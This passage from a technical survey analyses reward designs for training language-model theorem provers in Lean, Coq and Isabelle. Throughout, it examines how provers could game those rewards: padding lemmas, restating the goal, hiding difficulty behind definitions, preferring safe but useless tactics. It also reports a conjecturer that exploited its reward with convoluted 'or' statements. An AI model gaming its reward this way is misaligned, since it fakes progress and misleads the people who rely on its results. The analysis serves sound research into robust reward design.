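The simplest choice is to let Φ be minus the number of open goals. Opening a padding subgoal then subtracts 1 from the reward and closing it adds 1, so the agent gains nothing however often it does this. But real progress also earns nothing. If the prover splits the divisibility theorem into `by_two` and `by_three` and proves `by_two`, it started with one open goal and still has one, so its total is 0. The padded sketch and an attempt that did nothing also get 0. To reward the genuine sketch, Φ has to depend on how much work the remaining goal will take.

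### Estimating the work that remains

*QEDCartographer* trains a model to make that estimate. It values a goal that needs k more steps at γᵏ and multiplies the values of separate goals, which its developers call obligations. They dropped the explicit reward term from the standard reinforcement learning equation because their version already gives a tactic credit for closing an obligation.

This scoring reverses TacticZero's preference in the example with p and q. With γ = 0.9, a goal that `simp` can close has value 0.9. If the agent instead splits it into two cases that `simp` can close, this route has value 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, because it takes three steps instead of one.

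A pointless step therefore gets no reward if the estimates are right. The developers first trained the estimator on human proofs, setting the target for each obligation to γ raised to the number of tactics in its proof. If the agent later found a shorter proof, they used its length instead. If every suggested tactic caused an error on an obligation, its target was 0. They left out obligations whose proofs took six or more steps to save time, and those that took only one or two because these didn't help. The estimator therefore learned mostly from proofs of three to five steps, and its estimates for harder goals depend on how well it generalizes.

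QEDCartographer also uses the estimator only to choose which partial proof to extend next. The model that proposes tactics learned from human proofs and doesn't receive these rewards. QEDCartographer therefore tests whether the values are good for guiding a search, but not whether a prover trained to maximize them would exploit their errors.

The learned values guided search fairly well. On CoqGym, a benchmark drawn from open-source Coq projects, QEDCartographer proved 21.4% of the test theorems, compared with 19.8% for Proverbot9001, the best earlier tool of its kind. When both tools proved a theorem, QEDCartographer's proofs averaged 5.9 tactics and Proverbot9001's averaged 7.9. In a more direct test on proofs about CompCert, a verified C compiler, a search that used the learned values proved 22% more theorems than the same search using the tactic model's own probabilities.

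The evaluation doesn't compare these values with explicit subgoal rewards in the same system. *QEDCartographer*, presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2025, criticizes TacticZero's hand-tuned rewards because they can leave an agent stuck with a poor strategy. This criticism is based on how such rewards behave in general, not on measurements of TacticZero.

### Counting goals after each tactic

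Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025), in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, reward the tactic model itself, and they use the number of goals. Their system, LeanListener, starts from an existing prover called ReProver. At each state of a human-written proof, the model proposes several tactics and Lean tries each one. A tactic that causes an error earns 0. Any other tactic earns

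$$r = 2 \ln\!\left(1 + e^{(G_{\text{before}} - G_{\text{after}})/2}\right)$$

where G is the number of open goals. This gives the following rewards:

| Result of the tactic | Reward |
|---|---|
| Error | 0 |
| One goal becomes two | 0.95 |
| Number of goals stays the same | 1.39 |
| One goal closes | 1.95 |

A pointless step earns a reward of 1.39 as long as Lean accepts it. Examples are `exfalso`, which usually leads to a dead end, and a `have` that states n + 0 = n and proves it on the same line. Induction on n earns only 0.95, even when it is the right way to start, because it produces two subgoals, a base case and an inductive step.

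Suppose the model proposes four tactics for a single goal: two that cause errors, an induction, and a rewrite that achieves nothing. The trainer, which uses GRPO, gives the induction an advantage of about +0.60 and the useless rewrite about +1.33. A tactic that closed the goal would rank first, but the model is unlikely to propose one on a hard goal.

Unlike TacticZero's agent, however, the model can't accumulate reward by opening and closing subgoals. The trainer compares each tactic only with others for the same state and doesn't add up rewards over an attempt. Training also moves on to the next state of the human proof whatever the model proposed, so the model can't build a padded proof. The reward can still teach the model to prefer safe steps over useful ones.

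With LeanListener, the share of the model's top eight tactics that Lean accepted rose from 40.8% to 51.0%. The share of theorems it proved rose much less, from 52.76% to 53.21% on the main test set and from 40.86% to 41.11% on a harder one, though it was up to 20% faster. Rajaee and colleagues found that it failed to prove few of the theorems that ReProver could prove in one step, but more of those that took several. They suggest that looking more than one step ahead would help.

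Another experiment by Rajaee and colleagues shows more clearly that valid tactics aren't necessarily useful. They trained the model on pairs of tactics, one that Lean accepted and one that it rejected, without using the number of goals. In one version, the share of valid tactics rose to 44.8%, but the success rate fell to 50.85%, below its starting point. They suspect that the model learned to write longer tactics because the valid tactics in the training pairs tended to be longer. The version that counted goals did better, but it also used a different training method, so the comparison doesn't show how much the goal count contributed.

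### Scoring the tactics in a failed proof

Kim and Yun score individual tactics in a prover that writes the whole proof at once. Lean reports which tactics caused errors, and the trainer gives each tactic a score:

| Tactic | Score |
|---|---|
| In a proof that Lean accepts | 1 |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.05 |
| In a failed proof, at or after the first error | −0.1 |
| In a proof that takes Lean more than 15 seconds to check | 0 |

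The trainer subtracts the group's success rate from each tactic's score and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token, which typically names the tactic. If every attempt in the group fails, the usual advantages are all zero, but the tactic scores still penalize errors, and they penalize sound steps in failed proofs half as much.

If one attempt in a group of four succeeds, the tactic scores matter less because most of the signal comes from whether the whole proof succeeded. The first token of each tactic in the successful proof gets a total advantage of about +2.48. In the failed proofs, it is about −0.88 for a sound tactic and −0.93 for one at or after an error.

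Does a sound but pointless tactic earn anything under this scheme? In a proof that Lean accepts, it gets the same score as the tactic that solved the problem. In a failed proof its score is negative, but training changes how likely the model is to choose one tactic over another. Suppose the prover is stuck on a theorem it never proves. A harmless `have` costs 0.05, while a real attempt at the goal usually causes an error and costs 0.1. The harmless step then becomes more likely relative to the real attempt. Putting off the error costs nothing extra, because a tactic's score doesn't include the penalties that come after it. (The time limit creates an even stranger incentive, since a proof too slow to check scores better than any other failure.)

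Kim and Yun describe a failure of this kind. The problem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to find all functions f on the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). Their trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers for a and b, simplified the results and ran `omega`, which can't solve problems like this. Only `omega` got the larger penalty, although the substitutions before it had made little progress. The usual solution sets a to 0 and 1 but leaves b free.

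This one example doesn't show that the reward caused the behavior. The starting model already wrote redundant steps, and one of its proofs in the paper ends with repeated `assumption` tactics. The model's average proof length also stayed stable during training, which is some evidence against widespread padding, although a model could replace useful steps with useless ones without writing more.

The rule about the first error also lowers the scores of tactics in subgoals proved after a failure. Kim and Yun argue that a model writes each tactic on the basis of what came before, so nothing after an error can count as valid reasoning. But subgoals are often independent. If the prover fails on `by_two` and then proves `by_three`, every tactic in the proof of `by_three` scores −0.1, whereas the same tactics would have scored −0.05 if `by_three` had come first. Even so, removing the rule reduced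 success on miniF2F from 59.2% to 58.2% when the prover had 64 attempts per problem.

Kim and Yun trained two models on 10,000 problems and tested them on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and benchmark | Attempts | Before this training | Outcome reward only | With tactic scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
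| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 32 | 55.9 | 55.7 | 57.1 |
| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 64 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 32 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 18.6 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 64 | 19.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | 32 | 54.9 | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | 64 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 32 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 64 | 17.7 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

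Tactic scores beat the outcome reward in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other, but the gains were small. The largest was 1.4 percentage points on miniF2F, or about three of 244 problems, and the standard deviations of the results were as high as one point.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from penalizing sound tactics less. When Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a failed proof the same score of −0.1, STP-Lean solved 57.7% of miniF2F with 32 attempts and 58.7% with 64, about the same as with the full method. Most of the improvement on miniF2F therefore seems to come from something else, perhaps the extra weight on the first token of each tactic. The smaller penalty appears to matter more on ProofNet, where the model trained with equal penalties solved 17.6% with 32 attempts and 18.1% with 64. Both results are about a point below the full method, and the 64-attempt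 result is also below that of the outcome reward alone.

Other variants also lost the advantage. Spreading each score over all of a tactic's tokens gave 57.8% on miniF2F with 64 attempts, no better than the outcome reward. Also crediting each tactic with the rewards that came after it, which is closer to how TacticZero's agent learns, gave 57.5%, and Kim and Yun found that version unstable to train.

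Kim and Yun also relate their scores to potential-based shaping. They show that the scores within any single attempt equal differences in a potential. This doesn't give the protection described earlier, because the potential depends on how the attempt ends. The same opening tactics score 1 each if the proof succeeds and −0.05 each if it fails. Kim and Yun therefore offer the theory as a way to interpret their rewards and don't claim that it guarantees anything about the best strategy.

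*Leanabell-Prover-V2* reports no obvious improvement from structural rewards, and its developers kept a simple reward for success or failure with a smaller one for correct formatting. They trained only on theorems that the starting model proved in one eighth to one half of its attempts, and their training method discards any group of attempts that all fail. If they tested structural rewards under the same conditions, those rewards could only affect groups that already contained a complete proof. Even for the hardest of these theorems, only about 4% of 24-attempt groups would fail entirely at the start of training, so partial credit had little missing signal to supply.

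## Experiments that pay for each proved lemma

When a prover states its own lemmas, the trainer can treat each one as a separate theorem and reward its proof even if the main proof fails. Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024) tested this idea most directly in *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*. Their system, ProD-RL (ProD is short for Proof Decomposer), gives full credit for a proved lemma even if the prover never proves the theorem it was meant to support.

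### Proofs as trees

ProD-RL works with the proof assistant Isabelle. While writing a proof, the model can state a lemma between two special markers and use it immediately. It then tries to prove the lemma separately, and may state more lemmas as it does so. The proofs form a tree with the theorem at the top. At a fixed depth, the model must finish without new lemmas, which keeps the tree finite.

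To check whether a proof in the tree is locally correct, the system puts the proposed lemmas before it, with `sorry` as their proofs, and runs Isabelle. A globally correct proof can use lemma proofs from different attempts. If one attempt proves `by_two` and another proves `by_three`, the system can use both to complete a sketch from a third attempt.

The theorems come from the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), a public library of Isabelle proofs. Proof writers often put helper lemmas before a difficult theorem, and earlier tests let the prover use them. Dong and colleagues removed these lemmas, so their prover has to come up with its own. With four attempts at each theorem, a fine-tuned model proved 39.7% of the test theorems when it had the helper lemmas and 35.7% when it didn't.

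### Credit for proving and credit for stating

In each round of training, the model writes proof trees for 5,000 theorems, Isabelle checks every proof, and the model then learns to imitate its own proofs, some more strongly than others. The weight of a locally correct proof is

$$w = \gamma^{h} \prod_{i=1}^{k} V(l_i)$$

where h is the length of the proof, l₁ to lₖ are the lemmas it proposes, and V(l) is a learned estimate of the chance that the prover will prove l. A proof that isn't locally correct has weight 0. The discount γ is e^(−0.0005), which is mild. If h counts tokens, a proof of 200 tokens keeps about 90% of its weight.

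This is the product rule, except that a lemma the prover has just proved keeps its estimated chance instead of counting as 1. Dong and colleagues use the estimates to make the updates less noisy.

Suppose the model splits the divisibility theorem into `by_two` and `by_three`, proves `by_two` and fails on `by_three`. If the estimates match the chances used earlier (0.25 and 0.4), the weights are as follows, ignoring length:

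| Proof | Isabelle's verdict | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem, assuming both lemmas | Accepted | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 |
| `by_two` | Accepted | 1 |
| `by_three` | Rejected | 0 |

If the proof of the theorem had contained an error, its weight would have been 0, but the proof of `by_two` would still have had weight 1.

The table also shows that proving a lemma and stating it receive separate credit. The proof of `by_two` is its own training example, with the lemma's statement in the prompt. Training on this example makes the model better at proving `by_two` but does not directly train it to state the lemma. The statement is part of the theorem's proof, so the model learns to write it only to the extent that the theorem's proof has weight in training.

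A model that states and proves nine padding lemmas therefore adds nine examples with weights close to 1, but none of them rewards it for stating the lemmas. Stating them even lowers the sketch's weight, by about 17% if each lemma has an estimated chance of 0.99 and together they add 180 tokens. The padding still wastes some training, since some updates go to proofs the model can already write.

The formula protects less well against a restated goal. The lemma `reordered` has the same 0.1 chance of being proved as the theorem, so a sketch that relies on it has weight 0.1, as does the honest split. A direct proof has weight 1 but succeeds only once in ten attempts, so it also averages 0.1. With these numbers, the formula favors none of the three. If V overrates `reordered`, restating the goal becomes the best choice.

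ProD-RL applies the weights through REINFORCE, a training method that is simpler than GRPO and doesn't divide by the spread of rewards within a group. A proof with weight 0.1 therefore has a tenth of the influence of a proof with weight 1.

The system encourages the model to propose lemmas partly through how it samples proofs. It ranks the theorems in a batch by how likely the model is to propose lemmas for each one, then makes the model propose them for the top half. The model also writes a proof without lemmas for every theorem, so the training data includes both approaches.

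### The two filters

Dong and colleagues added two filters. The system discards a sketch if a proposed lemma directly implies the theorem. It also deletes a lemma from a proof if the proof still works with every reference to that lemma removed.

The second filter would remove the padding lemmas from the padded sketch of the divisibility theorem, so the model would learn from a cleaner proof than the one it wrote. The system might also discard the sketch because of `reordered`, depending on what counts as a direct implication. The paper's only example is a lemma identical to the theorem, and a test for identical text would not catch a sum with its terms swapped.

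A decomposition can also pass both filters and leave nearly all the difficulty in one lemma. For the divisibility theorem, the prover could propose one lemma for n = 1 and another for every n greater than 1. Neither lemma alone implies the theorem, and the proof needs both. But the first takes one line of arithmetic to prove, and the second is as hard as the original theorem. ImProver 2's check for goals that a single automated tactic can close would catch the first lemma. The weight of this sketch would be about 0.1, so the product rule would neither reward nor penalize the split.

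Dong and colleagues don't say whether a lemma's proof stays in the training data after the system deletes the lemma from a sketch. It probably does, because the model writes proofs of all the proposed lemmas before the filters run, and the system then adds a training example for each proof the model generated. As described, the filters change or discard the proof where the model proposed the lemma, but not the lemma's own proof.

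The deletion test also needs a working proof, so if Isabelle rejects the proof of the theorem, the test can't identify which lemmas that proof needed. The prover can then get full credit for proving any true lemma it stated, relevant or not. This happens most on theorems that are too hard for the prover, which are the ones partial credit is meant for.

The paper doesn't report how many proposals the filters caught or include a version of ProD-RL trained without them, so it is unclear how often the model restated goals or padded its proofs, and whether the filters improved the results.

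### Results on new theorems

Dong and colleagues started from Llemma 7B, a language model for mathematics with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version on 312,000 examples to propose lemmas, and another to prove theorems without them. They then trained both with reinforcement learning on AFP theorems. ProD-RL trained for 20 rounds, and newly proposed lemmas made up 37.7% of its replay buffer, the store of earlier examples that training reuses.

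The AFP test set has about 4,300 theorems from parts of the library that no training theorem depends on. AFP 2023 has about 2,000 theorems from files submitted after Llemma's training data ended. The models had 16 attempts at each AFP theorem and 64 at each miniF2F problem. The table gives the percentage they proved.

| Model | AFP test | AFP 2023 | miniF2F validation | miniF2F test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
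| Plain, fine-tuned | 43.4 | 39.4 | 46.3 | 40.6 |
| Plain, after reinforcement learning | 42.4 | 37.7 | 40.6 | 38.9 |
| With lemmas, fine-tuned | 40.8 | 36.5 | 44.7 | 39.3 |
| With lemmas, after reinforcement learning (ProD-RL) | 45.5 | 39.5 | 41.4 | 39.3 |

ProD-RL beat the plain fine-tuned model by 2.1 points on the AFP test set, or about 90 theorems, and by 0.1 points on AFP 2023, or about two theorems. On miniF2F it trailed that model by 4.9 points on the validation problems and 1.3 points on the test problems.

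Reinforcement learning lowered the plain model's miniF2F scores more than the lemma version's. On the validation problems, the plain model lost 5.7 points and the lemma version lost 3.3. On the test problems, the plain model lost 1.7 points and the lemma version stayed level. Training on AFP theorems seems to have hurt both models on competition mathematics, so the lemma version's drop on miniF2F isn't clear evidence against rewarding lemmas. On the two AFP sets, reinforcement learning made the plain model slightly worse and improved the lemma version by 4.7 and 3.0 points.

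Part of that improvement closed an existing gap, because the lemma version scored below the plain one on all four sets before reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues suggest that the hard task of learning to propose correct lemmas had distracted the model from learning to write direct proofs. On the AFP test set, 2.6 points of the gain closed the gap and the other 2.1 went beyond it.

The two versions differed in more than partial credit. ProD-RL generated more proofs per theorem during training and had more examples to learn from. At test time, each attempt by a plain model was a single proof, while each ProD-RL attempt was a tree of proofs, and ProD-RL could combine lemmas from all 16 trees. ProD-RL therefore used more computation per attempt, which may explain some of its lead.

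The ProD-RL paper doesn't include a version of the method that learns from a lemma's proof only when the prover has also proved the theorem, which would be a cleaner test of partial credit. Only a remark about the formula compares ProD-RL with expert iteration, in which a model learns only from its successful proofs. In that remark, a proof has weight 1 if it is globally correct and 0 otherwise, so a proved lemma would still get full credit even if the theorem it belongs to was not proved.

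The AFP test set is large enough that the choice of theorems probably doesn't explain a gap of two or three points. Variation between training runs might explain some of it, but the results table gives only one figure per model and no measure of that variation. ProD-RL did worse after 15 rounds than after 10, which Dong and colleagues attribute to possible instability in training. It still did much better than the fine-tuned lemma version at every stage they tested.

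They also broke down the results by the depth of the human proof (its number of lemma layers). Most of ProD-RL's gain came from theorems with a depth of at most 2. On deeper theorems, success was rare with or without lemmas, and the improvement wasn't significant. The tests limited ProD-RL's own trees to depth 2, so it couldn't have reproduced the structure of the deeper human proofs. Even so, rewarding lemmas made little difference on the hardest theorems, where an outcome reward gives the least to learn from.

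Dong and colleagues found that ProD-RL failed to propose meaningful lemmas on miniF2F. They suggest that such problems usually don't need a hierarchy of lemmas. That fits the small gain Baba and colleagues got from lemmas there.

### Three kinds of lemma from training

Dong and colleagues also read some of the new lemmas from training. They describe three typical cases but don't say how often each occurs, and they warn that their examples lean towards easier theorems because much of the AFP is hard to check by hand.

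One theorem that ProD-RL decomposed is about the size of a set A after an element x is inserted. The size stays the same if x was already in A and goes up by one if it wasn't. (An infinite set stays infinite.) ProD-RL proposed one lemma for each case and combined them in a single line.

This decomposition is sensible, but it doesn't save much work. The lemma for x already in A is trivial, because inserting x leaves the set unchanged, so nearly all the work is in the other lemma. It is much like splitting the divisibility theorem into n = 1 and n > 1. It passes the two filters because the proof uses both lemmas and neither implies the theorem alone.

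The second example is a reworded library lemma. The AFP already contains the fact that if A is a subset of B, then A is no larger than B, stated as a single implication. ProD-RL's version is mathematically identical but puts the premise and the conclusion on separate lines.

The figure of 37.7% probably includes lemmas that are new only in their wording, since Dong and colleagues discuss the reworded lemma as one of the new ones. The paper's abstract says the reward goes to "correct and novel" lemmas, but neither filter checks for novelty.

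The theorem in the third example, from graph theory, states that the shortest path from a vertex to itself has length 0. ProD-RL proposed and proved a lemma that the shortest path between two vertices is no longer than any path connecting them, but its proof of the theorem contained mistakes. Dong and colleagues classify the lemma as new but not useful to the original proof, and the model still trained on it.

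However, the lemma looks relevant to the theorem. The path consisting of u alone has length 0, so by the lemma the shortest path from u to itself has length at most 0. Lengths can't be negative, so it must be 0. The model seems to have found a good lemma and then failed to use it. In this case partial credit rewarded useful work that an outcome reward would have left unrewarded. The example also shows how hard it is to tell from a failed proof whether a lemma was useful, even for people who read it closely.

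### Useless lemmas as extra practice

Dong and colleagues argue that training on such lemmas can help the model even if the lemmas don't help prove the theorem. They describe the reworded lemmas as data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of existing examples to a training set. They also attribute part of ProD-RL's improvement to the lemmas that weren't in the original data.

They connect this to hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017. Suppose a robot tries to push a block to one spot but pushes it to another. The attempt still shows how to reach the second spot, so the trainer changes the goal to that spot and treats the attempt as a success. *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay* (2021) applied the method to theorem proving. In ProD-RL, a failed attempt at the divisibility theorem can become a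 successful attempt at `by_two`.

Hindsight replay favors easy goals because each new goal is one the agent has already reached. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) had to address this bias in Minimo, the agent they present in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*. Minimo starts from the axioms of a subject, invents conjectures and tries to prove them. In arithmetic, it might conjecture that 2 + 1 = 0. It can't prove this, but during the search it may prove that 2 + 1 = 3, which becomes a new training example.

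A single search can produce hundreds of these facts, and many searches produce the same ones. Minimo keeps a fact only if it is new, because otherwise trivial statements like 0 = 0 would fill the training data. It also removes steps that the proof of the new goal doesn't need. Neither check measures whether a fact is useful, but Minimo has no target theorem that the fact could help prove.

Poesia and colleagues trained Minimo without hindsight to test how much it helped. The agent proved only 10% to 20% of its conjectures in the first batch and learned little from the rest. Over five rounds, the conjectures it could prove became easy for it and stayed easy. With hindsight, it kept finding harder ones in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. The agent with hindsight also got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and an arithmetic game, although it hadn't trained on them.

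These results support the argument that by-products of a failed proof search make good training data. But Minimo's harder conjectures were mostly longer and more complicated versions of simple ones. In group theory, the conjecture with the longest proof in the last round was about an expression that multiplied the identity element by itself several times. The agent couldn't store a lemma and build on it, so it had few other ways to make a statement difficult.

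ProD-RL's results also fit the extra-practice explanation fairly well. Practice on AFP-style lemmas should help most with similar theorems, and ProD-RL's lead over the plain fine-tuned model was largest on the AFP test set, almost zero on AFP 2023, and negative on miniF2F. If the model had mainly learned to plan, it should have improved more on theorems that need several layers of lemmas.

More proofs alone can't explain the gain, because the plain model also trained on its own proofs of AFP theorems and got slightly worse. ProD-RL had new statements to train on, which may explain its gain.

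*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, combined lemma-based proofs with reinforcement learning, using models as small as 7 billion parameters. This approach used its attempts more efficiently than writing each proof in one piece, and it kept improving where ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped. The abstract similarly attributes this to wider exploration, and describes the generated lemmas as a way to create synthetic data during training. It doesn't mention a separate reward for each lemma, so the result supports training provers to decompose proofs but isn't direct evidence for partial credit.

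### When more practice doesn't help

If useless lemmas are good practice, a prover that generates more of them should learn faster. Bailey, Wen and colleagues, including Dong and Ma, later tested something close to this in Lean 4. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The first, a solver, tries to prove a fixed set of 3,323 problems. For each problem the solver hasn't solved, the second copy, a conjecturer, writes a simpler, related one for practice. The third, a guide, rates how relevant and clearly written each practice problem is.

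Unlike ProD-RL, this system rewards the conjecturer, the model that states problems. The conjecturer's reward is the guide's rating multiplied by a difficulty score. The solver attempts each practice problem eight times, and if it succeeds in a fraction s of the attempts, the difficulty score is 1 − s. Problems it never solves, and the 30% it solves most often, score 0 instead. The maximum difficulty score is therefore 7/8, for a problem solved once.

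An easy padding lemma like `side_fact` would therefore earn no reward. The solver also trains only on problems that it proves in at most half its attempts, a cutoff that ProD-RL doesn't have, so it wouldn't train on a proof of `side_fact` either.

Bailey and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. They fitted a curve to each run's progress to estimate the share of the 3,323 problems it would eventually solve.

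| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full system | 67.1% in the long run |
| No guide | 65.5% in the long run |
| Conjecturer not trained | Worse than either, but better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Conjecturer not shown the unsolved problems, and no guide | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

Without the guide, the conjecturer exploited its reward in a different way, by writing long statements that joined many claims with "or". Eventually more than 80% of its problems had conclusions of this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems, and the average conclusion was nearly ten times as long. These problems were hard enough to earn a reward, and the solver could still prove some of them, but it learned little from them. For example, given a target problem about the side lengths of a triangle, the full system wrote a version that assumed an order for the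 sides, which is a natural first case to prove. The system without the guide wrote a convoluted string of alternatives.

The version without the guide gave the solver far more provable problems to train on, yet it solved fewer of the target problems throughout training. This contradicts the simplest extra-practice argument, that any additional proved statement helps. The long-run estimates differ by only 1.6 points, though, and Bailey and colleagues treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. Even with its convoluted problems, the version without the guide did much better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

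Relevance made a bigger difference. When the conjecturer didn't see the unsolved problems, it still produced many provable ones that were difficult for the solver, but practicing on them didn't help with the targets. ProD-RL's lemmas are more like the problems the conjecturer wrote when it did see the targets, since the model proposes each lemma while trying to prove a particular theorem. That may be why training on lemmas from failed proofs helped, even though ProD-RL had no way to check whether they were relevant.

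The comparison isn't exact, because Bailey and colleagues measured progress on the problems the solver trained on, while Dong and colleagues tested on new theorems. The practice problems also never become part of a proof, so these experiments test their value as training material, not as steps towards the theorem.

After a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues also rewrote the guide's instructions by hand to mark down flaws they had found in the generated problems, so its ratings partly reflect faults that people had already noticed. They expect harder problems to need a guide that learns during training, for instance by giving high ratings to practice problems that soon lead to a solution of the target.

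Simon, Eble and Radons (2026), in *Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, propose a more direct way to measure the usefulness of proof ideas written in ordinary language. Their method extracts several candidate ideas from a known proof, hides the proof, and has the solver attempt the theorem with each idea in turn. The idea that leads to the most successes gets the highest score. A restated goal would presumably score badly, because it gives the solver nothing new. They haven't yet run experiments, and the method works only on theorems that already have a proof.

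## Experiments that score a decomposition before its lemmas are proved

Proving lemmas takes time, and on hard theorems most attempts fail. A trainer can avoid the wait by scoring a decomposition as soon as the prover proposes it. This rewards the prover for finding a good split, so it gains nothing directly from adding lemmas it can already prove. But the trainer must estimate how hard each unproved lemma will be. Goedel-Code-Prover counts the symbols in each lemma's statement, and Seed-Prover 1.5 uses a language model's assessment.

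### How Goedel-Code-Prover scores a split

Goedel-Code-Prover writes Lean proofs that programs are correct. Each task has a program, a precondition describing the allowed inputs and a postcondition describing the right output. The main example in *Goedel-Code-Prover* is a program that returns the one number that appears only once in a list where every other number appears twice. The theorem states that the program does so for every such list.

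The model proposes some lemmas and a proof of the theorem that uses them. The system then takes three steps, none of which involves proving a lemma:

1. Lean checks the proof of the theorem, assuming the lemmas. The proof has to use every lemma explicitly.
2. A tool called quickcheck tries each lemma on up to 1,000 random inputs. A single counterexample to any lemma rejects the whole decomposition.
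3. Another tool counts the operators in the theorem and in each lemma. These include logical symbols such as "and" and "for all", and operations such as addition or taking the length of a list. Variables and type labels don't count.

A decomposition that fails either check scores 0. Otherwise its score is

$$S = \max\left(1 - \frac{\bar d}{d(G)},\; 0\right), \qquad \bar d = T \log \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{d(L_i)/T}$$

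where d(G) is the theorem's operator count, d(Lᵢ) is the count for lemma i, and T is a smoothing constant. When T is small, d̄ is close to the count of the largest lemma, so this is a version of the hardest-lemma rule with symbols standing in for difficulty. The developers didn't use the plain maximum because it gives no credit for simplifying one of two equally large lemmas.

The example theorem has 18 operators. One lemma about the number that appears once has 7, and another about the remaining numbers has 8. With T = 1, d̄ is about 8.31 and the score is 1 − 8.31/18, or about 0.54. The table compares this split with some invented alternatives, assuming that each passes both checks.

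| Decomposition of the 18-operator theorem | Score if T = 1 | Score if T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two lemmas, with 7 and 8 operators | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| The same two, plus nine padding lemmas with 1 operator each | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Six lemmas with 3 operators each | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| One lemma with 15 operators | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| An exact restatement of the theorem | 0 | 0 |

With T = 1, the nine padding lemmas lower the score by only 0.0003. The rule that the proof must use every lemma wouldn't exclude them, since a single `have` line is enough to use a lemma. But they can never raise the score, so it creates no incentive to add them.

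With T = 5, the same padding costs more than half the score. A larger T works as a charge on the number of lemmas, since k lemmas of equal size d give d̄ = d + T log k. It can also reverse the ranking of honest splits, as the first and third rows show. The choice of T therefore matters a good deal, but *Goedel-Code-Prover* doesn't give the value used in training. (It does mention a temperature of 0.9, but that controls how randomly the model writes.)

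The counts in real tasks also seem to be much larger than in the example. Before training, d̄ averaged between 271 and 437 on the three test sets. At that scale, T = 1 would make the formula almost identical to the plain maximum. If one lemma had 180 operators and another had 170, halving the smaller one would change d̄ by less than 0.0001. The smoothing has a noticeable effect only if T is large enough to match the typical differences in operator count between lemmas.

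The fourth row of the table shows a split that leaves nearly all the difficulty in one lemma. The first part of the postcondition is that the list isn't empty. A prover could prove that part in the main proof and leave all the other parts to a single lemma. If this removes 3 operators, the score is 0.17. That is much less than 0.54, but if every other attempt in the group scores 0, GRPO gives this near-restatement the same advantage it would give a perfect decomposition in its place.

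Random testing is useful because a false lemma can imply anything. But it can miss false lemmas, especially those with a demanding precondition. For example, few random lists contain exactly one number that appears once and have every other number appearing twice, so quickcheck's random inputs rarely test a lemma that assumes this. Even a true lemma that passes may be far too hard to prove.

### Short statements that are hard to prove

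The score assumes that shorter statements are easier to prove, which is often false in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem has about 17 operators by a hand count, roughly as many as the theorem about finding a number in a list.

The divisibility theorem shows how this affects the reward. If each "for all", implication, comparison and arithmetic operation counts as one operator, `six_divides` has seven operators. The lemmas `by_two` and `by_three` have five each because they omit the hypothesis 0 < n. With T = 1, the honest split scores 0.19. All of that credit comes from dropping an unneeded hypothesis, so the split would have scored 0 if the theorem had been stated without it.

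The lemma `reordered` keeps the hypothesis and scores 0, as a restated goal should. But if the prover also drops the hypothesis, the lemma has five operators and scores 0.29, more than the honest split.

A prover might also shorten a lemma by hiding part of it behind a name:

```lean
def f (n : ℕ) : ℕ := n ^ 3 + 5 * n
lemma hidden (n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n) : 6 ∣ f n := by sorry
```

This lemma is the original theorem, so the theorem follows from it in one step. Its score depends on whether the tool counts `f` as one operator or expands its definition.

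| Decomposition of the divisibility theorem | Operators in each lemma | Score if T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| `by_two` and `by_three` | 5 and 5 | 0.19 |
| `reordered` | 7 | 0 |
| `reordered` without the hypothesis | 5 | 0.29 |
| `hidden`, counting `f` as one operator | 5 | 0.29 |
| `hidden`, counting the operators inside `f` | 7 | 0 |

The published example suggests that Goedel-Code-Prover follows a mixture of these rules. The theorem's formal statement consists mostly of the names of the precondition, the postcondition and the program. The count of 18 includes operators that appear only inside the precondition, so the tool must have expanded that name into its definition. But the list of operators also includes `filterlist`, a helper function defined in the same file, under its own name. Some of a lemma's difficulty could therefore probably go uncounted if it is inside a helper function, but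 not if it is in the precondition or postcondition.

The prompts ask the model for lemmas and a theorem, not new definitions, and *Goedel-Code-Prover* doesn't specify whether the system would reject a new definition. But the program already supplies some convenient names. One lemma in the finished proof concludes that the number returned by `FindSingleNumber` appears once in the list. This is the central claim about the program, yet the conclusion has only three operators if the program's name counts as one. There is no report of the model deliberately hiding difficulty behind such names.

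The score can also fail to reward a good lemma because its statement is too long. In the same proof, the model shows that every number other than the answer appears exactly twice. It uses the lemma that two numbers that each appear once must be equal. If some other number appeared only once, it would have to equal the answer, a contradiction. The lemma makes the rest of the argument easy, but by a hand count its statement has slightly more operators than the claim it supports, so this step would score 0 if judged as a separate split.

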